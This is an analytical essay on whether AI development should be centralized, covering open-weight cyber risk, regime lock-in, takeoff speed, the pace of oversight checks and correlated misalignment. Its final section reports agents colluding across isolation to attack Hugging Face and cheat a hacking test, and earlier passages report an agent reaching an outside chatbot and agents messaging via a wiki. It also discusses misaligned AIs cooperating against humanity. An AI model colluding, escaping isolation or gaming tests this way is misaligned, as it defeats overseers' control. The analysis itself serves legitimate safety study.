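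These lags roughly show how long one company can delay wide access by keeping its own model closed. A general agreement not to publish could delay it longer, but only if nearly everyone joined. By Raschka's figures, if Chinese developers alone had stopped publishing, the best open model in December 2026 would have been only about three months further behind.

A few months can be valuable to a defender who is ready to use them. After getting early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A study summarized by Mediafax counted the flaws disclosed, though not those fixed, by 13 large American firms that had early access. They disclosed about 120% more than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms would suggest,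 but only about 40% more than a comparison group of large firms outside China would suggest.

### Training without a data center

Withholding a model would gain less time if people could train strong models without a large company's data center. In decentralized training, many people contribute their own computers over the internet, and no central body coordinates them.

The main obstacle has been communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies must regularly be synchronized. Chips in a data center do this over very fast connections. Newer methods reduce the communication needed, often by a factor of about 500, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. During the training of one model, INTELLECT-1, the copies were synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

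By mid-2025, startups had used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. GLM-5.3 has about 75 times as many parameters. The early models did worse on tests than ordinary models of the same size, although their developers were mainly trying to show that the method worked. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because they have far more chips and can adopt any useful new method.

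Decentralized training matters more for how long a ban would last. Even if every company stopped publishing weights, volunteers could still train an open model. If they also ran it across a network with no central operator, there would be no obvious place to switch it off. Someone could also split a large training run among several cloud providers so that each part fell below a reporting threshold. But the same technique would make it harder for one government or company to monopolize AI, as Kryś and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence that it could undermine a ban is therefore also a reason to expect a monopoly to be less permanent.

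### Whether defenses make a released model harmless

If defenders repaired every flaw GLM-5.3 could find, anyone could still download the model, but it would do little damage to software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic that defenders can do this, claiming they "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

Publishing a fix can also help attackers until users install it. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Some organizations take years to install a fix. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital,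 can change tactics in a week.

The release of GLM-5.3 tested some of these fears. A few weeks later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more break-ins, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a disaster. Serious flaws then emerged in widely used software, including the one in PHP, in a wave that some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

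The evidence so far mostly supports him. Hacktron found no convincing public sign that criminals had exploited the PHP flaw on a large scale by October 26, although many servers were still vulnerable. It offers two possible reasons: stolen data is hard to turn into money without risking prison, and open models may not yet be good enough to adapt an attack to each target. The first should last, but the second will disappear as open models improve. Two months is also a short time to judge by, and victims don't always notice or report a break-in.

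Biological defenses take much longer to put in place, so a capability to design pathogens could stay dangerous for decades after its release. Even where defenses eventually catch up, deaths that occur in the meantime can't be undone.

### How AI could keep a regime in power

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the best-known case that control could become permanent. It argues that advanced AI could remove the usual reasons regimes and institutions end or change.

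The first is the ruler's death, since a successor may want something different. An AI system doesn't age, and its owners can keep exact copies in many places, so a system put in charge of carrying out a founder's wishes could outlast any person.

Officials and soldiers also defect. The loyal AI systems that might help someone seize power could keep preventing defections afterward, and could watch one another for signs of disloyalty.

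Finally, values drift as each generation reads a constitution or a holy book differently from the last. Digital storage can preserve the founders' instructions without error, and the regime could also keep an original copy of the AI that understood them. If a later version faced a hard decision, it could restart the original and ask whether the decision fit the founders' intentions.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if it were strong enough to defeat any outside threat. They argue that this is possible, not that it will happen.

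Each step is open to objection. The AI has to be reliably loyal, which nobody yet knows how to achieve with very capable systems. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible should therefore worry less about permanent human rule and more about AI takeover. Perfect storage also doesn't settle what old instructions mean in new circumstances. The original AI might give an answer its founders would have hated when asked about something they never imagined, and different copies might disagree.

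The argument also requires that the regime have no serious rivals. If two or three powers each had advanced AI, any of them might defeat or undermine the others, and even the founders of a single regime could turn against each other. These are good reasons to doubt that a regime would last a million years, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it would last a century, which is all most decentralizers need for their case.

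### How long autocracies last

If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having ended, is:

ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − p)

At 3% a year, that is about 23 years. At 0.3%, it is about 230.

In 1999, the political scientist Barbara Geddes calculated that since the Second World War, military regimes had lasted an average of about 9 years, personal dictatorships 15 and one-party regimes 23. If the risk of ending were constant, about 11% of military regimes, 7% of personal dictatorships and 4% of one-party regimes would end each year.

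| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (typical military regime) | 6 years | Less than 0.01% |
| 4% (typical one-party regime) | 16 years | 1% |
| 3% | 23 years | 5% |
| 0.3% | 230 years | 74% |
| 0.03% | 2,300 years | 97% |

A few regimes last much longer than average. The Soviet Union survived for almost 70 years, and the governments of China and North Korea have lasted more than 75. The end of a regime also doesn't necessarily free its people. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later studied 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010 and found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. If that held for a regime with a 3% yearly chance of ending, its people would wait about 46 years for an even chance of something better than a new autocracy.

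AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the risk to cut it from 3% to 0.3%. History suggests that keeping rulers alive would contribute little. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Loyal soldiers and officials would matter far more. Svolik found that about two-thirds of the 303 dictators removed unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 fell to insiders in a coup.

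But a single remaining cause of collapse can limit how long a regime lasts. Suppose AI eliminated coups, uprisings and succession crises, but a foreign rival still had a 1% chance each year of bringing the regime down. The regime's half-life could not exceed 69 years. Whether AI-backed control would last for generations or for millennia therefore depends mainly on whether any rival survives.

Even 69 years is far longer than a hacking model is likely to remain dangerous to well-maintained software. For software, then, entrenched control would probably be harder to undo than open release, although it is much less certain to happen than the loss of control that follows a release. In biology the two mistakes are closer, and open release is the harder one to undo if a released model could help someone cause human extinction.

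### Starting closed and opening later

Centralizers reply that keeping a model closed preserves a choice, because the developer can still publish it later but can't take it back once it's published. Economists call this option value. The argument doesn't depend on which mistake lasts longer.

Suppose publishing a new model has an 80% chance of bringing society 50 units of benefit and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Publishing it immediately would yield 20 units on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100). Suppose also that a year of testing would show whether the model was safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 45 units. Waiting, and publishing only if the model proved safe, would yield 36 units on average (0.8 × 45). So it can be right to wait even when immediate release looks beneficial.

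This assumes that the model's holder will publish it if the tests go well. If there is only a 50% chance of that, waiting is worth 18, slightly less than immediate release. Closed control may also be dangerous. If the holder were certain to publish a safe model, but the year of waiting carried a 2% chance of an entrenched regime that did 1,000 units of harm, the value of waiting would fall from 36 to 16.

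Decentralizers doubt that whoever holds control would give it up, and often say that governments rarely hand back emergency powers. Many cases fit this claim, such as Syria's state of emergency, which began in 1963 and lasted 48 years. American presidents have kept renewing a national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. But the record is mixed. The early Roman Republic repeatedly gave dictators sweeping powers for up to six months, and for centuries the dictators generally gave them back. Britain's Parliament postponed elections during the Second World War, but the country held one in 1945 that removed Winston Churchill from office.

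Those Roman dictators and British ministers depended on soldiers, officials and voters who expected them to step down. A government or company with far better AI than anyone else might not depend on such people. Forethought similarly argues that in a very fast takeoff, the first AGI project might return power to others by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but that the choice would be its own.

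The option-value argument is much stronger for keeping weights private than for putting one authority in charge. If several competing companies keep their models closed, any of them can publish later, and none can control the others in the meantime. Giving a single body exclusive control also keeps the weights private, but it could leave everyone else unable to insist on their release.

### Steps that keep both options open

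A short delay does little harm and is easy to end. Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security companies controlled access to GLM-5.3 before publishing it. The two-week delay was long enough for some testing but far too short for most organizations to fix what those companies found. A longer delay could still have a fixed end date, so that the developer would have to give independent reviewers a reason to extend it. Without an end date, the developer could keep the model closed by doing nothing.

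Developers can also withhold one dangerous discovery instead of a whole model. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and urged organizations to switch to newer methods faster. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstates the agency's statement. Withholding such discoveries is sensible if the companies publish the details once most organizations have switched. Even then, anyone who has already copied encrypted messages could decode them later.

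Davidson and colleagues propose sharing a closed model with several independent institutions. This would slightly increase the risk of theft, but outsiders could still argue for opening the model.

Governments that created a joint AGI project could make its powers temporary. Forethought suggests an interim arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of Intelsat, a communications satellite organization, did. They founded Intelsat under temporary agreements in 1964 and replaced those agreements in 1973 with permanent ones that reduced American voting power. But the United States could give up votes in Intelsat without giving up military power. An expiry date for an AGI project would have little effect unless members other than the leading one held enough chips, model weights or military power to enforce it.

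## How the speed of AI progress affects checks on developers

The members of a joint AGI project can enforce an expiry date only if they notice in time that the leading member is breaking the deal. Other limits on developers have the same weakness. Rivals, courts, legislatures, auditors, reporters and employees all need time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. The faster AI progresses, the further ahead a developer can get before they finish.

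### How AI could speed up its own development

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would probably come from a feedback loop in which AI does some of the research that improves AI, and the improved AI then does more of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for a loop strong enough to compress years of progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

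By one estimate, once AI can match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Progress wouldn't become a thousand times faster, because the easiest discoveries run out, researchers duplicate one another's work, and experiments need computers, data and time. A training run alone can take three months or more.

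Researchers weigh these forces with a number called r, which compares the growth of the artificial workforce with the rising difficulty of further discoveries. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But the estimates rely on limited data, and software alone might not be enough to produce this speedup if larger models need proportionally larger experiments.

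Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for an acceleration that sustains itself without any more people or chips:

a + b × c > 1

Here, improving existing algorithms by 1% directly raises the rate of new improvements by a% and makes AI c% more capable. Making AI 1% more capable raises the rate of new improvements by b%. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total, a + bc, is 0.8, so the acceleration dies out. If research came to depend more on AI and b rose to 1, the total would be 1.2 and the acceleration would sustain itself. It could still stop later, for example if AI did all the coding but people had to choose the experiments. The loop could also make AI much better at AI research without making it much better at other work.

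### How long each check takes

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's own account to show that deciding what to do and acting took longer than noticing the behavior. An automated monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

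Checks outside the company take much longer than checks inside it. The table gives one example of each and shows how much progress, measured at today's pace, would happen during the same delay if AI advanced ten times faster.

| Check | Example | Time taken | Progress in that time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Stopping the OpenAI agent | About 3 hours | A little over a day |
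| Press | Revealing that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board | Weeks | Months |
| Auditors | Publishing doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a warning threshold | 16 weeks | 3 years |
| Rivals | Matching a leader who is four months ahead | 4 months | More than 3 years |
| Legislatures | The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | More than 3 years | 33 years |
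| Courts | First ruling in the US government's search monopoly case against Google | Almost 4 years | 38 years |

Legislatures and courts would be the first checks to fail if they had to start from nothing, but they do better when the rules already exist. A judge can order a temporary halt within days if somebody brings a case with good evidence. Two bills that members of Congress introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let cabinet secretaries issue emergency orders to AI companies. These powers could cut the time to decide from years to days, but officials would still have to find out that something was wrong. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

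Faster AI progress would also make outside audits less useful, because they take months to appear. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published its review on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's February report came out in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). A three- or four-month wait is tolerable while models improve at their present pace. If they improved ten times faster, the auditors would be describing models that the company had long since replaced.

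Auditors also need access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a second, larger study of how fast the company's research is going. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is serious, but the redactions also keep the public from seeing how fast Anthropic is going.

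Reporters and rivals mostly see released models, which can be months behind what a company uses internally. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration is hard to see in its public models and becomes clear only when unreleased ones are included.

Employees are the fastest check on developers, but AI is taking over much of the work that lets them serve as a check. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, reading them all at that rate would take almost two years, although a company could assign more people in an emergency. Companies also have a reason to remove people from the process. Anthropic reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the wait, a session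 would be about five times as fast. Employees can still put pressure on their managers, and 1,386 at leading AI companies have signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They will have less influence if the companies can do research without them.

### What a lead is worth

Rivals are a different kind of check because they can speed up too. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and AI capability, on some measure, doubles every D months. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then:

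2^(L/D)

A four-month lead with a four-month doubling time gives a ratio of 2. If progress becomes ten times faster, the doubling time falls to 0.4 months, and the same four-month lead gives a ratio of about 1,000.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 0.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 181 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 32,768 |

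If the follower speeds up by the same amount at the same time, it needs only 0.4 months to cover what used to take four, and the ratio stays at 2. But a follower that achieves the same speedup on its own, four months after the leader, stays four calendar months behind and faces the ratio of 1,000. The ratio therefore depends largely on whether followers can use the leader's advances right away, by buying access to its models, reading its research or hiring its staff. They have fewer advances to use if the leader keeps its best model for its own researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this sharing and finds that shared improvements can make progress feed on itself across the whole field, even when progress would not do so within any one company.

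A ratio of 1,000 doesn't mean a thousand times as much power. If the measure is the length of task an AI can complete, the leader's AI can do jobs that would take a person 1,000 hours, while the follower's can do one-hour jobs. That would be an enormous advantage in writing software but would help much less in running a port, and a follower with a secure network might need only a modest AI to keep it secure. Diminishing returns would also eventually slow the leader and let the follower catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that.

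### Whether six months would be decisive

Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the leader might find a strategy that the defenders hadn't thought of, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout an intelligence explosion. But he also expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, so the careful companies would fall behind.

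Davidson replied that slow construction would make such a lead less decisive. An AI that designs a better weapon still needs factories to make it, and a rival half a year behind would have time to respond. If he is right, one company among several solving alignment might be enough, and he counts this as a reason not to merge the companies into a single project.

This is a good answer to a leader that needs robots and factories, but a weaker one to a leader that can get what it wants through computers or by persuading officials, since neither requires much construction. Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace as a place where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Kokotajlo added that keeping a country's power grid safe from hackers wouldn't be enough if the leader's AI also commanded a huge force of military robots. Building that force would take time, however, so the disagreement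 is about how much of that time the follower could use.

### Why diffusion may be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability turns into power so quickly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic summary of their argument, describes four steps in which researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organizations and laws adapt. The earlier steps depend on lessons from the later ones. For example, AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person in about three hours because it could practice against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads.

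Many people can also use AI without using it much. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now two years old, and AI can do much more, but people often try a tool without reorganizing their work around it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They reject fast takeoff, and in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That second judgment looks less certain now, though they said at the time that their argument didn't depend on it.

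AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an official AI tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The reply argues that only three groups of users really matter for the *AI 2027* scenario: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model on their own research the day it is ready.

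I find the reply most convincing about abuse by a few, which needs only a few adopters.

Harm that depends on millions of people changing how they work should arrive slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a company could use a superhuman model only internally, or a government could give one to its army, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

### One cautious leader or an unchecked one

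People who want a single leading project often cite fast takeoff. If several companies are within weeks of one another, none of them can stop to fix a dangerous model without falling behind. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A project with a 12-month lead could stop for six months and still be ahead.

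Decentralizers start from the same premise but reach the opposite conclusion. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". If capability doubled every 0.4 months, a project with a 12-month lead would be about a billion times as capable as its nearest rival. No real measure of capability would stay meaningful over that range, but a lead that let a cautious project stop safely would also let a reckless one ignore everyone else.

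Someone who expects a fast takeoff could therefore take either side. That belief mainly rules out relying on ordinary institutions to react in time. People who expect a slow takeoff can still rely on them, and have less need either for one dominant project or for drastic measures to prevent one.

Amodei would rather slow everyone down. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A company could then complete at most six rounds of self-improvement a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule would need a careful definition of a new model, since companies can keep improving an existing one after its main training. It would leave many companies building AI but give one agency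 power over all of them, and the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to keep the regulators in check. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a rule that bound only American companies could use up that lead.

### What the measurements show so far

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the doubling time. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the newer data, puts the recent figure at about three and a half months, and Pistillo and colleagues use roughly four. But METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest model it had tested by then was at that limit.

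Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The share doesn't measure how much faster the research is going, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the company was less certain in a private version, where it put the most likely figure just under 2 and called a higher one plausible. METR later said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

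METR's larger study took 11 weeks and included unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest outside evidence so far, despite its redactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

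Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates of the effect range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of such gains, and METR had criticized Anthropic's earlier survey on similar grounds. Even if the employees were right, a 12-fold gain for individuals but only a doubling for the company would suggest that something else was holding research back.

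On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. This superseded its August statement, made less than three months earlier. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based the November claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself.

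A doubled pace of AI progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. In September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each point gained on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated the actual gain at around 9%, and rising. The calculation is rough and predates METR's study. Two researchers worked on both, so the results are not fully independent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before anyone sees it accelerate.

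Decentralizers who rely on ordinary institutions would have a stronger case if that 9% gain stopped rising, if the speedup remained confined to tasks with clear answers, or if companies found that they needed ever larger experiments. Their case would be much weaker if the gain stayed above 15% for several generations of models, because courts and legislatures could no longer catch up after the fact.

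The right response would then depend on whether the followers sped up with the leader. If they did, the companies could still check one another, but none could safely stop alone, which favors a limit on all of them and an authority able to enforce it. If the leader's best internal model moved further ahead of everyone else's, decentralizers would have a stronger case for requiring the leader to share access to it, and supporters of a single project would have to defend whichever company happened to be ahead.

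It would also help to know whether the checks are getting faster. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how long people take to review and fix the problems that monitors flag. They also suggest planting flaws in AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, much as American airport security tests its screeners by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens.

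## Whether misalignment is the main danger

Reviewers who miss a planted flaw could also miss one that an AI system introduced in pursuit of its own aims. People who think AI systems will probably have such aims tend to want fewer developers. Every project that trains a more capable system adds another chance of producing a misaligned one, and competition leaves each project less time to look for problems. But whether one developer is safer than five also depends on whether one misaligned system could cause a disaster alone, whether one aligned system could prevent it, and whether the developers would all make the same mistake.

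### Five projects with a 10% risk each

Suppose each of five projects has a 10% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence. With only one project, the risk of disaster would be 10%.

Suppose five projects each have an independent 10% chance of failing to align their system. If one misaligned system is enough to cause disaster, all five projects have to succeed. The chance of that is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the risk of disaster is 41%. If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, disaster happens only when all five projects fail, and the risk is 0.1^5, or 0.001%.

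Both figures assume that the projects fail independently. If their methods are so similar that they all succeed or all fail, both figures become 10%, the same as the risk with one project. The table shows the cases in between, where the projects have some chance of succeeding or failing together and are otherwise independent.

| Chance that the projects share a fate | Risk if one bad system is enough for disaster | Risk if one sound system is enough for safety |
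|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 38% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The possibility that all AI systems fail together is a serious concern for anyone relying on at least one of them being sound. Even a 10% chance of this makes the risk of having no sound system a thousand times higher than it would be if the systems failed independently.

Aligned systems might also be able to contain one misaligned system but not two. Five independent projects would then carry an 8% risk of disaster, slightly less than the risk from one project. If a disaster required three misaligned systems, the risk would be 0.9%.

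Competition would probably make each project riskier. Suppose a single careful project has a 10% chance of failing. If one sound system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, five independent projects are safer than the single one as long as each has less than a 63% chance of failing. But if one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, each of the five would have to cut its risk to about 2% to match the single project.

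When misalignment is very likely, changing the number of projects doesn't make anyone safe. If each project has an independent 90% chance of building a misaligned system, one project leads to disaster 90% of the time, and five do so 59% of the time even if one aligned system is enough to prevent it. Someone who thinks misalignment is this likely has good reason to want no projects at all, as MIRI does, and little reason to want exactly one.

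### Whether a good system can make up for a bad one

Online critics of Forethought's paper on merging Western AI projects adapted Bostrom's urn to argue that one misaligned system is enough to cause disaster. In their version, each new AGI is a ball drawn from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws. They think a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good, because killing people is easier than protecting them. If one project builds an aligned system and another builds a misaligned one three months later, the aligned system's head start may not help much. The critics would prefer a tightly controlled project that inspects each system carefully and uses the aligned ones for alignment research before anyone builds another.

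This argument depends on attackers having the advantage, so it is stronger for engineered pathogens than for an attack that requires factories and armies. This is why Davidson thinks one company that solves alignment might be enough.

Defenders of the paper add that a responsible company could help before anyone builds superintelligence, either by sharing a reliable alignment method or by producing convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. The critics reply that sharing a method would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and that evidence would help only if governments then stopped the other companies, which is a form of central control. One defender suggested that, for now, one good company can do more good than one bad company can do harm, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilization. This compromise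 would support several projects today and much tighter limits later.

Kokotajlo argues that what matters is that the most powerful systems are trustworthy. If so, the overall risk depends on the leading project. Suppose four careful projects each have a 10% chance of failing and a reckless one has a 40% chance. If careful work takes longer, the reckless project will probably lead, and the overall risk will be close to 40%. A single careful project would be safer, but merging the five wouldn't guarantee that the careful people ended up in charge.

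### Whether the projects would fail together

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, doubts that more companies would provide much variety. In a comment on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, he wrote that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their AI with similar methods and data.

Companies that train their models the same way could end up with the same failures. Many companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this method assumes raters can recognize good performance. If people can't recognize it in a system much more capable than they are, every company that relies on human ratings has the same problem.

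Current models make many of the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors always rise and fall together.

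A standard formula converts a correlation into a number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would together be equivalent to about 1.2.

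That second figure probably exaggerates how alike the companies' models are. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned in completely different ways. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a broader version of this point. Some questions are harder than others, so models will tend to miss the same ones. Whether they agree "too much" depends on which models and questions a researcher compares and how much agreement the researcher expects.

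Wrong answers are also different from misaligned aims. Two models can share a factual error because they were trained on the same websites, yet behave differently when they could deceive someone. The forecasting results are a reason to doubt that five companies provide five independent chances of success, but they don't show how often alignment failures would coincide.

Companies may become more alike over time, because copying an alignment method that seems to work takes less effort than inventing one. But a company in a hurry might copy a rival's design and skip the alignment work.

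Decentralizers who hope for one sound system should therefore want companies to use different alignment methods. People who think one bad system is enough to cause disaster should want companies to use the same methods, which would reduce the risk in the example from 41% to 10%. Some people on AI safety forums consider it lucky that companies build AI in much the same way, partly because researchers then have only one kind of system to study.

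### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate

Several misaligned systems might still be less dangerous than one if they had different aims and held each other back. But in the same discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Dividing an army among AI systems from several companies might not prevent this, since they could all be misaligned.

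Davidson asked why such systems would make deals only with each other. People could offer one of them a reward for exposing the rest, and use courts and contracts to make the offer believable. AI systems plotting to break the law would find it harder to trust each other's promises.

Suppose three misaligned systems plan to divide the world's resources equally, and their plan has a 50% chance of success. Each system's expected share is one-sixth. A system that cared only about its expected share and trusted people to keep their word would do better to accept an offer of one-fifth. It might accept far less if extra resources were worth little to it once it had enough for its main goals.

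Finnveden supports offering AIs deals but wouldn't rely on them. He thinks people are unlikely to credibly offer a large share of all future resources, and that handing it over would be a serious loss anyway. Once AIs are capable enough, people might also be unable to tell which system was lying about the others. Another commenter argued that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, so it would betray them once it no longer needed them.

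Deals are most promising while people can still check what an AI system tells them. For example, a system could reveal hidden messages that investigators could verify. Finnveden's objection would be much stronger if the deal depended on understanding a plan that no person could follow.

### What agents did in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far that AI agents will cooperate without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

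The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking together for ways to cheat. Most of the agents that joined the attack seem to have done so to learn how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but many were inclined to help their "peers". Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

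Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to participate.

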